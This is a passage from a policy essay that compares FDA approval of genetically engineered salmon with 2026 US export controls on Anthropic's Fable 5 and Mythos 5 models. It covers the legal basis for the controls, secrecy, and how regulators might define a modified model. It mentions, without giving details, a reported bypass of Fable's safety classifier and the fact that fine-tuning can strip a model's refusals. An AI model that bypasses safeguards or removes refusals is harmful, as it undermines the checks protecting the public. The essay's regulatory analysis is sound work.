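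- **Dangerous answers.** An answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained the information needed to build, say, a tool for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the answer, so the problem of "release" disappears. But the letter restricted all use of the models, including requests for recipes.

The letter's geographical reach is also a problem. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide, to civilians as well as military officers. Mayer Brown calls a requirement of that scope on these grounds unprecedented.

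The FDA had an easier task because it could identify the construct as its "article". Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that export law was built around the transfer of an identifiable item, while Fable was a continuously available service. The model's weights are an identifiable item, but Anthropic did not transfer them to customers.

Export law may have less force against a developer that publishes its model's weights than against one that keeps control of them, even though published weights are easier to modify. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and the Harvard essay considers this a plausible defense even for Fable. The exemption would probably help a developer that publishes weights, and it might also help downstream modifiers who publish altered versions.

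The government had other statutes to consider, but none was an obvious improvement:

- Commerce could have put the models on its list of controlled items. A rule from the Biden administration would have listed some model weights, but in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind it.
- Sanctions law reaches a wider range of dealings with foreigners, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress barred the use of this law against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.
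- A 2019 executive order on communications technology deals with threats from foreign adversaries. It was designed for imports, though, and Fable was going the other way.
- The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein calls that step legally dubious. In any case, the label concerns Anthropic as a supplier, and it would do nothing about a model that somebody else had modified.

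A customer with employees in Canada sued over the export controls on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The export statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so challengers must rely on narrower arguments such as this one. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether using a model is an export.

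Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, found its legal basis plausible and the facts unclear. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls its legal basis novel and uncertain. The essay seems more accurate about ordinary use of a model, although a control limited to the weights would probably have had a stronger legal basis.

### New safeguards, apparently the same weights

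Anthropic describes the fix as an improved safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The new classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to a less capable model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The company mentions no change to Fable's weights. As far as outsiders can tell, the government forced the model off the market and allowed it back after the developer changed a separate program that runs alongside it. A rule that covered only changes to the weights would not have applied to this modification, even though it was the one that mattered most to the outcome.

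The same is largely true of the difference between Fable and Mythos. They share a model but have different safeguards and users, and Commerce released them on different terms. (Their weights may not be quite identical, because Anthropic also trains models to decline dangerous requests.) For the salmon, the nearest equivalent to these safeguards is physical confinement, which the FDA made a condition of approval. But a safeguard such as a classifier is easier to replace than a fish farm, because its developer can change it overnight.

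### How the process compares with the salmon's

Both agencies applied an old law to a new product, but they went about it very differently.

| | AquAdvantage salmon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| How the agency announced its reading of the law | Draft guidance in 2008 and final guidance in 2009, with public comments in between | A private letter to one company, which Bloomberg published four days later |
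| Legal test | Whether the construct meets the statute's definition of a drug | Whether there is an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use, with no published explanation of how the models met it |
| Before the decision | No sale | Free to release |
| Public evidence | Summary of the safety data, environmental assessment and an advisory committee meeting | The company's account, press reports and later testimony to Congress |
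| Time taken | Twenty years from formal application to approval | Three days from launch to restriction, then 18 days until Commerce lifted it |

The FDA's process was much more open than Commerce's, and the FDA's reading of the law has survived a court challenge. Commerce's letter also got less scrutiny inside the government than an ordinary export license would. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

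The Commerce approach has the advantage of speed. A twenty-year process would be useless for a model that its developer may replace within months. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to give anyone access to all of Mythos's abilities, even a month of public consultation would have been too long.

There was also a better excuse for secrecy than in the salmon's case, because publishing the details of a weakness before the developer has fixed it helps attackers, while nobody could do much harm with the FDA's growth data. But this justifies withholding only the technique, not the legal argument or the standard a model must meet before it can return.

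The government has also become more secretive about its model testing. Shortly after the June order, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing group, to stop publishing its evaluations of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### An "FDA for AI" in practice

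Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the government had created an "FDA for AI" in practice without admitting it. Londoño works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposes FDA-style approval for AI. But he thinks the informal process, which he calls "a licensing system in disguise", may be worse. An agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress defines its powers. A company going through that kind of process would get public reasons and a chance to appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

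People with quite different politics reached a similar conclusion. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, describes the June order as a de facto and involuntary approval regime.

The criticism fits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 better than it fits Fable. Anthropic released Fable without needing anyone's permission, and the government intervened afterwards, which is closer to a recall than to licensing. OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government intervene over Fable.

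Kessler's testimony supports the critics, because a threat backs the process he described, so it is only weakly voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Londoño's comparison is probably too favorable to the FDA. He describes formal approval as somewhat predictable, but AquaBounty waited twenty years for a decision and then lost more than three years to an import alert. He also writes that Anthropic claimed officials had assured it that the model was safe. The company's statement of 12 June mentions testing with the government but no such assurances.

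The government has a serious security case. Kessler testified that the letter rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, as some reports had suggested. The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse advanced models. Anthropic itself says Mythos can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of an unacceptable risk had some factual basis, and the Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate.

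The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the bypass exposed those abilities. Anthropic says it did not, and that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown. But this account comes from the company under restriction, and the government has published no assessment to compare it with.

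Anthropic supported the government having such a power. On 10 June, two days before the letter, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* covered the company's proposal for legal authority to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that this action did not meet that standard. When the models returned, it asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

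### The benchmark and the designations since July

The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was demanding its release. The government had shown the framework to large companies but had largely left out open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), whose models are the easiest for other people to modify.

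On 29 September the White House announced a second executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. The accord includes independent audits and protections against models entering systems they shouldn't, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

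None of this made the June framework public, and no published version appears to have followed by early December. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. The benchmark was meant to be classified from the start, but the government has also published no definition of a covered frontier model beyond the order's reference to a secret threshold, and apparently no list of designated models.

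This would be a particular problem for a downstream modifier. Someone who fine-tunes a model for security work cannot know whether the new version crosses the threshold, or whether an earlier decision about the original still applies. AquaBounty, by contrast, could read the FDA's definition.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearance assess the tests, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Under this proposal, the benchmark could stay secret and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

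## What exactly is approved: the alteration or the whole product

Someone who fine-tunes a reviewed model can tell whether the review covers the new version only if the regulator defined what it reviewed. The FDA did this for the salmon. Its *AquAdvantage Salmon Approval Letter and Appendix* (2015) approves a single copy of the "α-form" of the opAFP-GHc2 construct. The copy must sit at a place in the genome called the α-locus, and the fish that carry it must be triploid, hemizygous, all-female Atlantic salmon from the EO-1α line.

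### The terms of the approval

Most of these terms exclude something quite similar to the approved fish. FDA's *Briefing Packet* (2010), which the agency prepared for its advisory committee, explains where they come from:

- **opAFP-GHc2.** The developers also made a construct called opAFP-GHc. The only reported difference is a stretch of about 75 DNA letters that does not code for protein, but the approval does not cover opAFP-GHc.
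- **α-form.** The construct changed when it entered the salmon's genome, and part of the sequence in front of the gene ended up behind it. The FDA approved this rearranged form, not the one that researchers injected.
- **α-locus.** The founder carried the construct in two places. The copy at the α-locus made fish grow faster. Fish with the copy at the β-locus grew normally, so AquaBounty bred the β copy out.
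- **EO-1α lineage.** The approval covers only descendants of one founder, a female called EO-1. If AquaBounty injected the same construct into new eggs, the FDA would evaluate the resulting fish separately.
- **Hemizygous.** The fish has one copy of the construct. A fish with two copies is outside the definition.
- **Triploid, all-female.** These words exclude males, and fish with the usual two sets of chromosomes, which might be able to breed.

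The FDA specifies a location because the same DNA sped up growth at one site in the genome but not at the β-locus. A definition that named only the construct would have covered fish that do not match the company's claim.

The approved fish are effectively sterile, so AquaBounty kept a separate breeding line of genetically female fish with two copies of the construct and used hormones to make some of them produce sperm. It used this sperm to fertilize eggs from ordinary salmon, so every offspring was female and inherited exactly one copy. It then applied pressure to the eggs to make them triploid. The breeding fish did not fit the approved definition, but the FDA covered them in the same application as part of the manufacturing process. A version of a model without refusals that an AI developer keeps for internal testing is similar to these breeding fish.

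The definition also does not have to hold for every egg. AquaBounty tested a sample from each lot, and at least 95 percent had to be triploid for the lot to be released. If a lot failed, the company tested a larger sample, and it had to destroy the lot if the combined result was still below 95 percent. In a lot of 100,000 eggs, the standard would allow up to 5,000 that fall outside the definition.

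"Triploid" and "all-female" describe the fish, not the inserted DNA. FDA guidance from January 2025 does not count making an animal triploid by pressure as an intentional genomic alteration, so that step alone would not need approval. The guidance states that the agency regulates the alteration, "not the animal itself", but a footnote defines the product as the alteration together with whatever the company sells that contains it, such as eggs, embryos or live animals. The FDA's approval letter is similarly ambiguous. It identifies the drug as the construct at its specific site, then uses the name of the fish, "the article" and "the product" interchangeably "for ease of reference".

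The FDA's legal position is therefore that it approved the alteration, but it defined the alteration partly by the animal that carries it.

### Four readings of "article"

The statute covers "articles" intended to affect the body, so someone has to decide what the article is. David considers four candidates and finds none convincing.

One candidate for the regulated drug is the DNA construct before anyone inserts it. David thinks this arguably makes more sense than the FDA's reading, because the construct is then a separate object that someone introduces into a living system. But researchers introduce it into an egg or an early embryo, while the statute refers to a body. If anything that affects cells counted as a drug, ordinary laboratory chemicals would too. A regulator could limit the rule to constructs intended to produce animals, but David doubts that this distinction would hold up when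 the research itself involves making animals.

This reading also has a more practical problem in the salmon's case. Researchers injected the construct only once, and every later fish in the line inherited it. The injected material also contained leftover DNA from the bacterial plasmid in which the developers had copied the construct, and the FDA had to confirm that none of it had entered the genome. The construct itself rearranged as it entered the genome, so an approval of the injected material would have described DNA that no salmon carries.

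If the article were the embryo, the body it affects would be the pregnant animal's. Artificial insemination would then count as giving a drug, since it has the same effect. Elizabeth Price, a legal scholar whom David quotes, objected in 1998 that this reading would require the FDA to approve all human embryos, "whether created by passion or the petri dish". The reading also doesn't fit salmon, because their eggs develop in water and there is no pregnancy.

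The FDA treats the altered DNA inside the animal as the drug it approves. David objects that courts have generally applied the word "drug" to things that come from outside and act on a body, while this DNA is part of the body. Normally a company makes a drug before anyone gives it to an animal, but here making it and giving it happen at once. The nearest precedent is *United States v. Regenerative Sciences* (2014), in which a federal appeals court held that a patient's own stem cells were a drug after a clinic had removed them, grown more of them and injected the resulting mixture back into the patient. David distinguishes the case on the ground that those cells left the body and came back, whereas an engineered animal's DNA was never outside its body.

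That is true of the fish AquaBounty sold but not of their founder, because a laboratory assembled the construct and injected it. David's objection is stronger against some newer products. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 528 — Intentional Genomic Alterations in Animals* lists the alterations that the FDA has approved, including the deletion of part of the CD163 gene in pigs. It is hard to see how missing DNA can be an article. The FDA's guidance addresses the practical problem by asking developers for enough of the surrounding sequence to identify the deletion.

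The FDA rejects the last candidate, the animal itself. The salmon is meant to be eaten, not to change the body of a person or another animal, so under this reading it would more naturally count as food, and most food needs no approval.

The FDA's reading is probably the most workable of these, though none is perfect. Under it, the agency approves something a laboratory can find in every approved fish, and the fish itself does not count as a drug.

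### The construct and the fish that carries it

In *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn*, the plaintiffs argued that the FDA was really regulating animals. They noted that the agency had done little to regulate how the construct gets into the salmon but had imposed detailed rules on where and how the salmon could live.

Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the construct "discrete and identifiable". He cited a 2016 Supreme Court case between Samsung and Apple over phone design only to define "article", but its holding also helps the FDA. The Supreme Court decided that an "article of manufacture" can be a whole phone or one of its components, even if the component isn't sold separately.

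Chhabria replied to the plaintiffs that regulating the salmon is "the only practical way to regulate the construct" and its effects. He imagined a drug that cures a fatal disease but makes patients contagious with mumps. The FDA might approve it on the condition that patients stay in quarantine until they are no longer contagious. This would restrict the patients' movements without classifying them as drugs. Whether the FDA may set conditions for the animals that inherit the construct is a separate question from whether the construct is a drug. The statute allows conditions that are "necessary to assure the safe and effective use" of a drug.

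The analogy answers the plaintiffs' argument well, but it makes the FDA's control over the salmon look more modest than it is. Patients leave quarantine, but a salmon carries the construct for life, and the company produced it for the sake of the construct, so the conditions govern its whole existence. The plaintiffs never argued that the particular conditions went too far, so Chhabria did not have to decide how much control over the animal the statute allows.

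An AI regulator could use this reasoning. If its statute had a similar clause, the regulator could define the article narrowly, as a particular modification, and still set rules for the service that runs the modified model.

### What the article would be for a modified model

A regulator could avoid the question by supervising developers instead of models. But a law structured like the one for the salmon needs an article to regulate, and each of David's candidates for that article has a rough counterpart in AI.

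| Salmon | Modified model | What a regulator could identify and test | What could change without a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct before insertion | Training data and procedure | The data, code and settings, and whether the data contain dangerous material | The model that somebody trains with them |
| Altered DNA in the animal | Difference between the old and new weights | Every number that changed, and how behavior differs from the original's | Filters, tools and standing instructions |
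| Embryo | Complete new weights | The exact file, and what the model can do with no filter around it | Filters, tools and standing instructions |
| Animal | Deployed system, with its safeguards and tools | How the service responds to requests | Very little, unless the approval lists permitted changes |

A regulator that reviews the training data and procedure could stop a dangerous modification before anyone makes it. But the same examples can affect two models differently, and even repeating the same training with the examples in a different order usually produces different weights. Similarly, a single construct produced two insertions with different effects in the salmon's founder fish.

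To find the difference between the old and new weights, a regulator would subtract one set from the other, number by number. This requires access to both sets, and the two models must have the same internal layout. The difference does nothing by itself and would probably be useless or damaging if added to an unrelated model, so the approval would also have to name the base model, just as the FDA named the site and the lineage. Approving the difference would let a regulator who had already reviewed the base model concentrate on what was new. But the size of the difference would be a poor guide to its importance, because a small change in the weights can remove a model's refusals.

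The complete weights are the easiest to identify. A regulator could check whether two copies are identical by comparing their hashes, short codes computed from the files. Fish are harder to check because breeding, unlike copying a file, does not reproduce the original exactly. AquaBounty therefore had to test breeding fish over the first three production cycles to confirm that they carried the right number of copies of the construct in the right place.

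However, a hash is too strict for most purposes. Developers often round a model's weights so that it needs less memory, which changes almost every number but usually has little effect on behavior. The FDA recommends a more flexible identity test for animals, which should show whether an animal contains the alteration and whether the alteration has changed significantly from the one the agency evaluated. A significant change is generally one that affects safety or effectiveness. To determine whether a change to a model is significant, a regulator would have to repeat at least some of the safety tests.

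Users encounter the deployed system, so tests of it are the most realistic. But a developer may adjust its filters and instructions every week, and if the approval covered the whole system, each adjustment could create a new product. If the developer publishes the weights, there is no single system to approve, because everyone who downloads them builds their own.

### Where a fine-tune stops resembling a construct

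The FDA generally treats each alteration at each site in the genome as a separate article. Applied to AI models, this rule could absurdly divide an ordinary fine-tune into millions of articles, one for each number it changed. But the FDA lets companies group some alterations. Its guidance gives the example of three alterations in pigs that a company could put in one application if all three are present in the animals it sells and are all meant to make pig organs more compatible with human patients. An AI regulator could likewise treat a fine-tune as one alteration if its changes are released together and serve a common purpose. The argument would be reasonable for a model fine-tuned on clinical notes, but weaker for a general update that improves programming, adds three languages and changes the model's tone.

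Grouping the changes would not explain what they do. The FDA's reviewers could examine the construct piece by piece, and they found nothing that clearly came from a known toxin or pathogen. They could also see that it had landed in a stretch of repeated DNA that does not code for protein, so it had probably not damaged another gene. For the most part, nobody can analyze a fine-tune this way. A regulator would know exactly which weights had changed but would still have to run the model to find out what the changes did.

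A low-rank adapter, the closest match to the construct, is easier to define. A modifier can keep the adapter's two small tables, *B* and *A*, in a separate file that attaches to particular tables in a particular base model. A regulator could approve "this adapter, in these tables, of this model", which is much like the wording for the salmon.

Even here the comparison is imperfect, because the numbers in the file do not uniquely identify the alteration. The model uses only the product *BA*. If somebody doubles every number in *B* and halves every number in *A*, the product stays the same and so does the model's behavior, although the file looks completely different. More generally, if *B* has eight columns, one can choose any invertible 8 by 8 table *M* and replace *B* with *BM* and *A* with *M*⁻¹*A*, because

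(*BM*)(*M*⁻¹*A*) = *BA*.

A regulator would therefore have to compare the adapters' matrix products rather than their files. A modifier can also merge the adapter into the main weights, which leaves no separate file to inspect. Anyone with the original weights could still recover the matrix product by subtracting them from the merged weights, apart from small rounding errors.

The FDA's term covers deletions, like the one in the pigs, as well as insertions and substitutions. A definition for AI would need to be similarly broad, because some of the most worrying modifications remove something, such as a model's refusals.

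### The same weights with and without a classifier

Suppose a developer offers a model with a safety classifier that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, and the same weights without the classifier to selected customers. Are these one product or two? Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came close to this arrangement.

The same weights deployed with and without a classifier are one product if the approved article is the training procedure, the weight difference or the complete weights, and two if it is the deployed system. If they are one product and the approval sets no other conditions, a developer could pass the safety tests with the classifier on and then sell the service with it off. If they are two, the regulator has to review the same weights twice, and each new version of the classifier might need another review.

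The FDA's approach to the salmon offers a solution, because under it the same article can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. An AquAdvantage salmon in an ocean pen would have the same DNA as one in a tank, and the construct would be the same article, but the approval does not allow ocean pens. Under the FDA's letter, departing from the conditions legally makes the article an unsafe new animal drug and any food that contains it adulterated. An AI regulator could likewise approve the weights for use with a classifier that meets a stated standard. Switching off the classifier would not create a new product, but the service would lose its approval.

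The FDA made sterility part of the product's identity, through the word "triploid", but treated the tanks as a condition of use. This division makes practical sense because an escaped fish is still triploid but is no longer in its tank. A model's trained refusals are more like triploidy, since they go wherever the weights go, while a classifier on the developer's servers is more like the tank. A regulator could reasonably define the approved model to include its refusals and make the classifier a condition. The refusals would be less dependable than triploidy, however, because a modifier can often fine-tune them away, while a fish farmer has no comparable way to make a triploid salmon fertile.

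If the model stays on the developer's servers, it seems best to treat the two versions as one article with different conditions. The regulator could reuse its tests of the weights and would need to check only that the right classifier was running for the right customers. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can enforce the use of the classifier, so the regulator should judge the model without it.

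## What an applicant has to prove

To win approval for the salmon, AquaBounty had to show that the construct was safe for the fish, that the fish was safe to eat, and that the construct did what the company claimed. The FDA reviewed the evidence in a fixed order, starting with the DNA and ending with the fish's growth. A separate environmental law added further requirements.

The FDA based its decision on multiple studies and records. It gave the most weight to controlled studies of the exact line of fish that AquaBounty wanted to sell, followed by uncontrolled studies of the same line, old hatchery records, and published research on similar animals. The 2010 advisory committee meeting drew 322,031 written comments. The FDA counted 38 of them as substantive in its published reply, *AquAdvantage Salmon*.

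### Identity and unintended changes

AquaBounty first had to show what it had put into the fish. It sequenced all of the inserted DNA at least twice, and the growth-hormone gene eight to ten times. It then used two other laboratory methods to confirm that the commercial line carried one copy of the inserted DNA, at one place in the genome.

An insertion can do damage by breaking one of the animal's own genes, or by creating a new protein where the inserted DNA meets the animal's own. The FDA thought both unlikely because the DNA around the construct is repetitive and non-coding. In 2010 it said the insertion might have deleted part of that DNA. When it later answered the comments, it stated that the construct interrupts one repeat without adding or removing any bases.

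This evidence concerns the insertion site. For the rest of the genome, the FDA relied partly on how the fish looked and developed. Apart from growing fast, they were much like ordinary salmon, so the insertion had probably not disrupted anything important. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of the health studies.

The environmental group Friends of the Earth argues that genetic engineering regularly causes unintended changes. Its *Engineering Harm* (2026) discusses animals that came after the salmon, including pigs engineered to resist a respiratory virus. Of 435 piglets, 90 carried the intended edit, and many also had other mutations. The developers discarded numerous animals with genetic abnormalities. These results show that the method is imprecise, but they are weaker evidence about the animals that reach the market, because a developer breeds from the best results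 and the FDA reviews the line that this selection produces.

### The health of the fish

AquaBounty's main safety study compared 24 engineered fish with 24 ordinary ones. Each group contained 12 diploid fish, which have the usual two sets of chromosomes, and 12 triploid fish, which have three. Including ordinary triploid fish let the FDA separate the effects of the construct from those of triploidy.

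Choosing the ordinary fish was hard because an engineered salmon is much bigger than an ordinary one of the same age and much younger than an ordinary one of the same size. AquaBounty used both comparisons on the FDA's advice. The ordinary fish among the 48 matched the engineered ones in size, and another 12 ordinary fish matched them in age.

| Group | Fish examined | Fish with an external abnormality | Fish with jaw erosions |
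|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, diploid | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Engineered, triploid | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary, diploid, same size | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Ordinary, triploid, same size | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ordinary, diploid, same age | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, triploid, same age | 6 | 4 | 0 |

(Examiners recorded the jaw erosions separately, after the fish had died.)

Most of the external abnormalities were slight and were associated with triploidy, not the construct. The jaw erosions, however, appeared only in engineered diploid fish, and the FDA concluded that the construct was the most likely cause. It reached the same conclusion about small patches of inflammation, which examiners found in the trunk kidney of 6 of the 12 engineered diploid fish and 2 of the 12 ordinary diploid fish of the same size. It considered both effects too mild to matter on a farm. Yet it concluded overall that the construct had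 caused "no unique adverse outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with the jaw erosions. The best defense of that conclusion is that the fish for sale are triploid, and no triploid fish had jaw erosions.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. If four of the 24 size-matched diploid fish would have developed jaw erosions regardless of the modification, all four would have been in the engineered group by chance about 5 percent of the time. Samples this small could also miss a real defect. If a defect affected 5 percent of engineered triploid fish, a sample of 12 would include no affected fish slightly more than half the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54).

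Several commenters made this objection. The FDA replied that the study examined many features of each fish in detail, and that closely related fish should show a common defect even in a small sample. The first point is fair, but the second helps only if the defect is common in that line.

Culling was a more serious problem. AquaBounty's hatchery was short of space and regularly killed surplus young fish, often without recording anything about them. If workers removed the deformed ones first, the survivors would look healthier than the line was. The FDA acknowledged this in 2010 and called it the main uncertainty about the health of the fish. Older hatchery records didn't resolve it, because their results varied widely between years. In the 2005 group, half of the 38 engineered triploid fish had severe irregularities, compared with about 1 percent of 82 ordinary ones. Two years later, 71.5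 percent of the ordinary triploid fish had slight or moderate irregularities, compared with 7.1 percent of the engineered ones.

After the meeting, the FDA asked for more data. AquaBounty supplied records on more than 150,000 engineered salmon and about 9,000 ordinary ones, from both Canada and Panama. The agency found no new kinds of abnormality and no higher rates, and concluded that culling had not hidden a problem. These records are much stronger evidence on deaths and visible deformities than the 48-fish study, but they probably add little on inflammation, which takes a microscope to find.

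There was little evidence on disease. The company exposed small fish, both engineered and ordinary, to one bacterial infection, and the engineered fish died somewhat earlier, though not obviously in greater numbers. The FDA noted that nobody had run comprehensive tests. Critics were more concerned. Friends of the Earth's *Canadian risk assessment finds GMO salmon susceptible to disease* quotes the group's campaigner Dana Perls as saying that the fish "has unique health problems".

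### Stability over generations

The FDA evaluates a drug once and assumes that later batches are equivalent. A pill manufacturer can easily check this, but salmon breed, so AquaBounty had to show that the construct passed unchanged from parent to offspring. It tested 72 fish from the third, fifth and seventh generations and found the construct intact and in place in all of them. The FDA recommends evidence from at least two generations.

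The test detects large changes, such as a lost, moved or duplicated construct, but it can miss a change in a single letter of DNA. The FDA accepted this limitation and relied on monitoring after approval to catch any small change that turned out to matter.

AquaBounty also had to show that it could reliably make the fish sterile. In 20 test batches, an average of 99.8 percent of eggs became triploid. For commercial production, the plan that the FDA reviewed in 2010 required at least 95 percent of the eggs in each lot to be triploid. It set higher thresholds for samples, because a sample can by chance have a larger share of triploid eggs than the lot it came from. At least 98 percent of the first 200 eggs tested had to be triploid. If they weren't, the company would test 700 more, and at least 96.4 percent of all 900 had to be triploid. In simulations, a lot with exactly 95 percent triploid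 eggs passed about 4 percent of the time.

### Food safety and the comparator

Food from the salmon had to meet the same safety standard as a food additive. Since no food is completely safe, the FDA applied this standard by asking whether the engineered salmon was as safe as other Atlantic salmon.

The comparison depends heavily on which other salmon one chooses. The FDA chose farmed fish, because wild salmon eat a different diet and their flesh differs for that reason alone. The evidence came in three parts:

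- **Hormones.** A laboratory tested 73 fish: 30 engineered, 33 ordinary fish from AquaBounty's farm and 10 from another farm. Growth hormone was too low to measure accurately in every one. Insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), a hormone that some commenters linked to cancer, was measurable in 6 engineered fish and in 11 of the ordinary fish from AquaBounty's farm. It seemed higher in mature engineered breeding fish than in their ordinary counterparts, but the difference was not statistically significant.
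- **Nutrients.** Three measurements differed significantly in at least one comparison: vitamin B6, folic acid and niacin. A laboratory that compares many nutrients should expect a few such differences by chance. The FDA looked further only at vitamin B6, which was higher in engineered breeding fish.
- **Allergy.** Laboratory tests found the engineered fish about as allergenic as farmed salmon. The FDA acknowledged limitations in these studies, but noted that people with a salmon allergy would probably avoid both.

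For vitamin B6 and IGF-1, the FDA went beyond comparing AquAdvantage salmon with other salmon. It assumed that someone ate a great deal of the fish with the highest measured level, then checked the resulting dose of B6 against recommended intakes and the dose of IGF-1 against what people's own bodies make. Both doses were too small to matter. The FDA thus used the comparison with other salmon to find differences that needed examining, and independent benchmarks to judge whether those differences were dangerous.

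Some commenters asked about long-term effects. The FDA replied that it had found no hazard that would justify a long-term study. It also defended AquaBounty's decision to leave out fish that did not look fit to sell, saying that nobody would eat them.

### Whether it grows faster

AquaBounty's growth study easily supported the claim in the FDA's approval, that significantly more of these salmon than of comparable ones reach 100 grams in a set time. The dispute was about whether this was the right claim, since 100 grams is at most a tenth of market weight. According to a letter to the FDA from Friends of the Earth, Canadian reviewers found that the salmon grew much more slowly in the company's commercial facility than in its experimental one, and that growth varied from fish to fish. They also found no evidence that the fish do not end up larger than ordinary salmon. AquaBounty never had to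 prove to the FDA that they don't, since the approved claim does not mention final size.

Commenters also pointed out that breeders might produce salmon that grow just as fast without engineering. The FDA answered that this was irrelevant, because a company testing a drug that makes cattle leaner compares treated cattle with untreated ones, not with the leanest breed on the market. The law also requires the agency to approve a drug that meets the requirements, even if the public dislikes the drug or something else works just as well.

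The proof of effectiveness is rigorous but narrow. It does not compare the AquAdvantage salmon with the best available fish, which is the comparison a farmer would want when deciding which salmon to buy.

### Too little proof, or too much

Critics distrust the source of the data as well as the amount. AquaBounty ran the studies on its own product, and Friends of the Earth objects that the FDA requires no independent scientific review of such data for engineered animals. The group also complains that companies can keep much of their safety information confidential.

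In reply to similar comments about the salmon, the FDA said that companies normally run the studies for both human and animal drugs. Companies must submit unfavorable results too, and the FDA can refuse approval if an unexplained omission would bias the review. Agency experts agreed to several of the study designs in advance. Inspectors compared selected health records with the hatchery's original logbooks and found that they matched. AquaBounty also let the agency publish a summary of all its data before the 2010 meeting, which the law did not require.

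These safeguards protect against fraud, but they do less to prevent honest choices that favor the applicant, such as testing growth in a facility where the fish happen to grow well.

Many animal scientists have the opposite complaint, that the FDA asks developers to prove an alteration has had no unintended effect anywhere, which no amount of testing can show. Van Eenennaam, Wells and Murray (2019), in *Proposed U.S. regulation of gene-edited food animals is not fit for purpose*, point out that any two healthy animals of the same species have millions of natural differences in their DNA. Breeders routinely use this variation without regulatory approval. If unplanned mutations were dangerous in themselves, ordinary breeding would need review too.

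The FDA's method partly addresses this complaint. The agency asked AquaBounty for a finite set of tests and a comparison with ordinary salmon, not proof that nothing else had changed, and left some of the remaining uncertainty to monitoring. It has also let some animals skip full approval, including heat-tolerant cattle whose alteration it judged similar to what conventional breeding can produce. Friends of the Earth criticizes the exemption for the cattle.

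The core health study of the salmon was too small to support much confidence by itself, and the FDA was right to ask for more evidence. But given records on 150,000 fish, it is hard to see how further study of visible deformities could have changed the decision.

### Approval regulation for AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. The testing and the veto reinforce each other. The regulator can demand good tests because it controls access to the market, and firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers.

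They give several reasons to doubt that this would suit frontier AI:

- **The product is unclear.** A drug reviewer can identify a molecule. Fine-tuning a model, or building it into a larger system, can change its risks, and it is uncertain when the result counts as a new product. Regulators also need similar products in order to pool data about harm.
- **Nobody can put numbers on the harm.** Reviewers of medicines know to check the liver, and they have decades of statistics on liver damage. With AI, people can list some possible disasters without being able to estimate their probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined.
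- **Risks may spread.** A drug usually harms the person who takes it. Harm from a model can reach people who never used it, for instance if somebody uses it to attack a hospital's computers.
- **Production is dispersed.** One company trains a model, another modifies it and a third offers it to the public. The companies further down the chain may lack the expertise, or the access to the original developer's information, to test it properly.

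These problems were smaller for the salmon, at least for fish health and food. One company made one product, and the FDA knew which organs to examine. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. They suggest, for example, that regulators could detect the training of new frontier models by the large amount of computing power it uses. But fine-tuning needs far less, so this method would miss most downstream modifiers. One of their diagrams shows this case, in which the regulator has full information about the original model but never sees the modified one.

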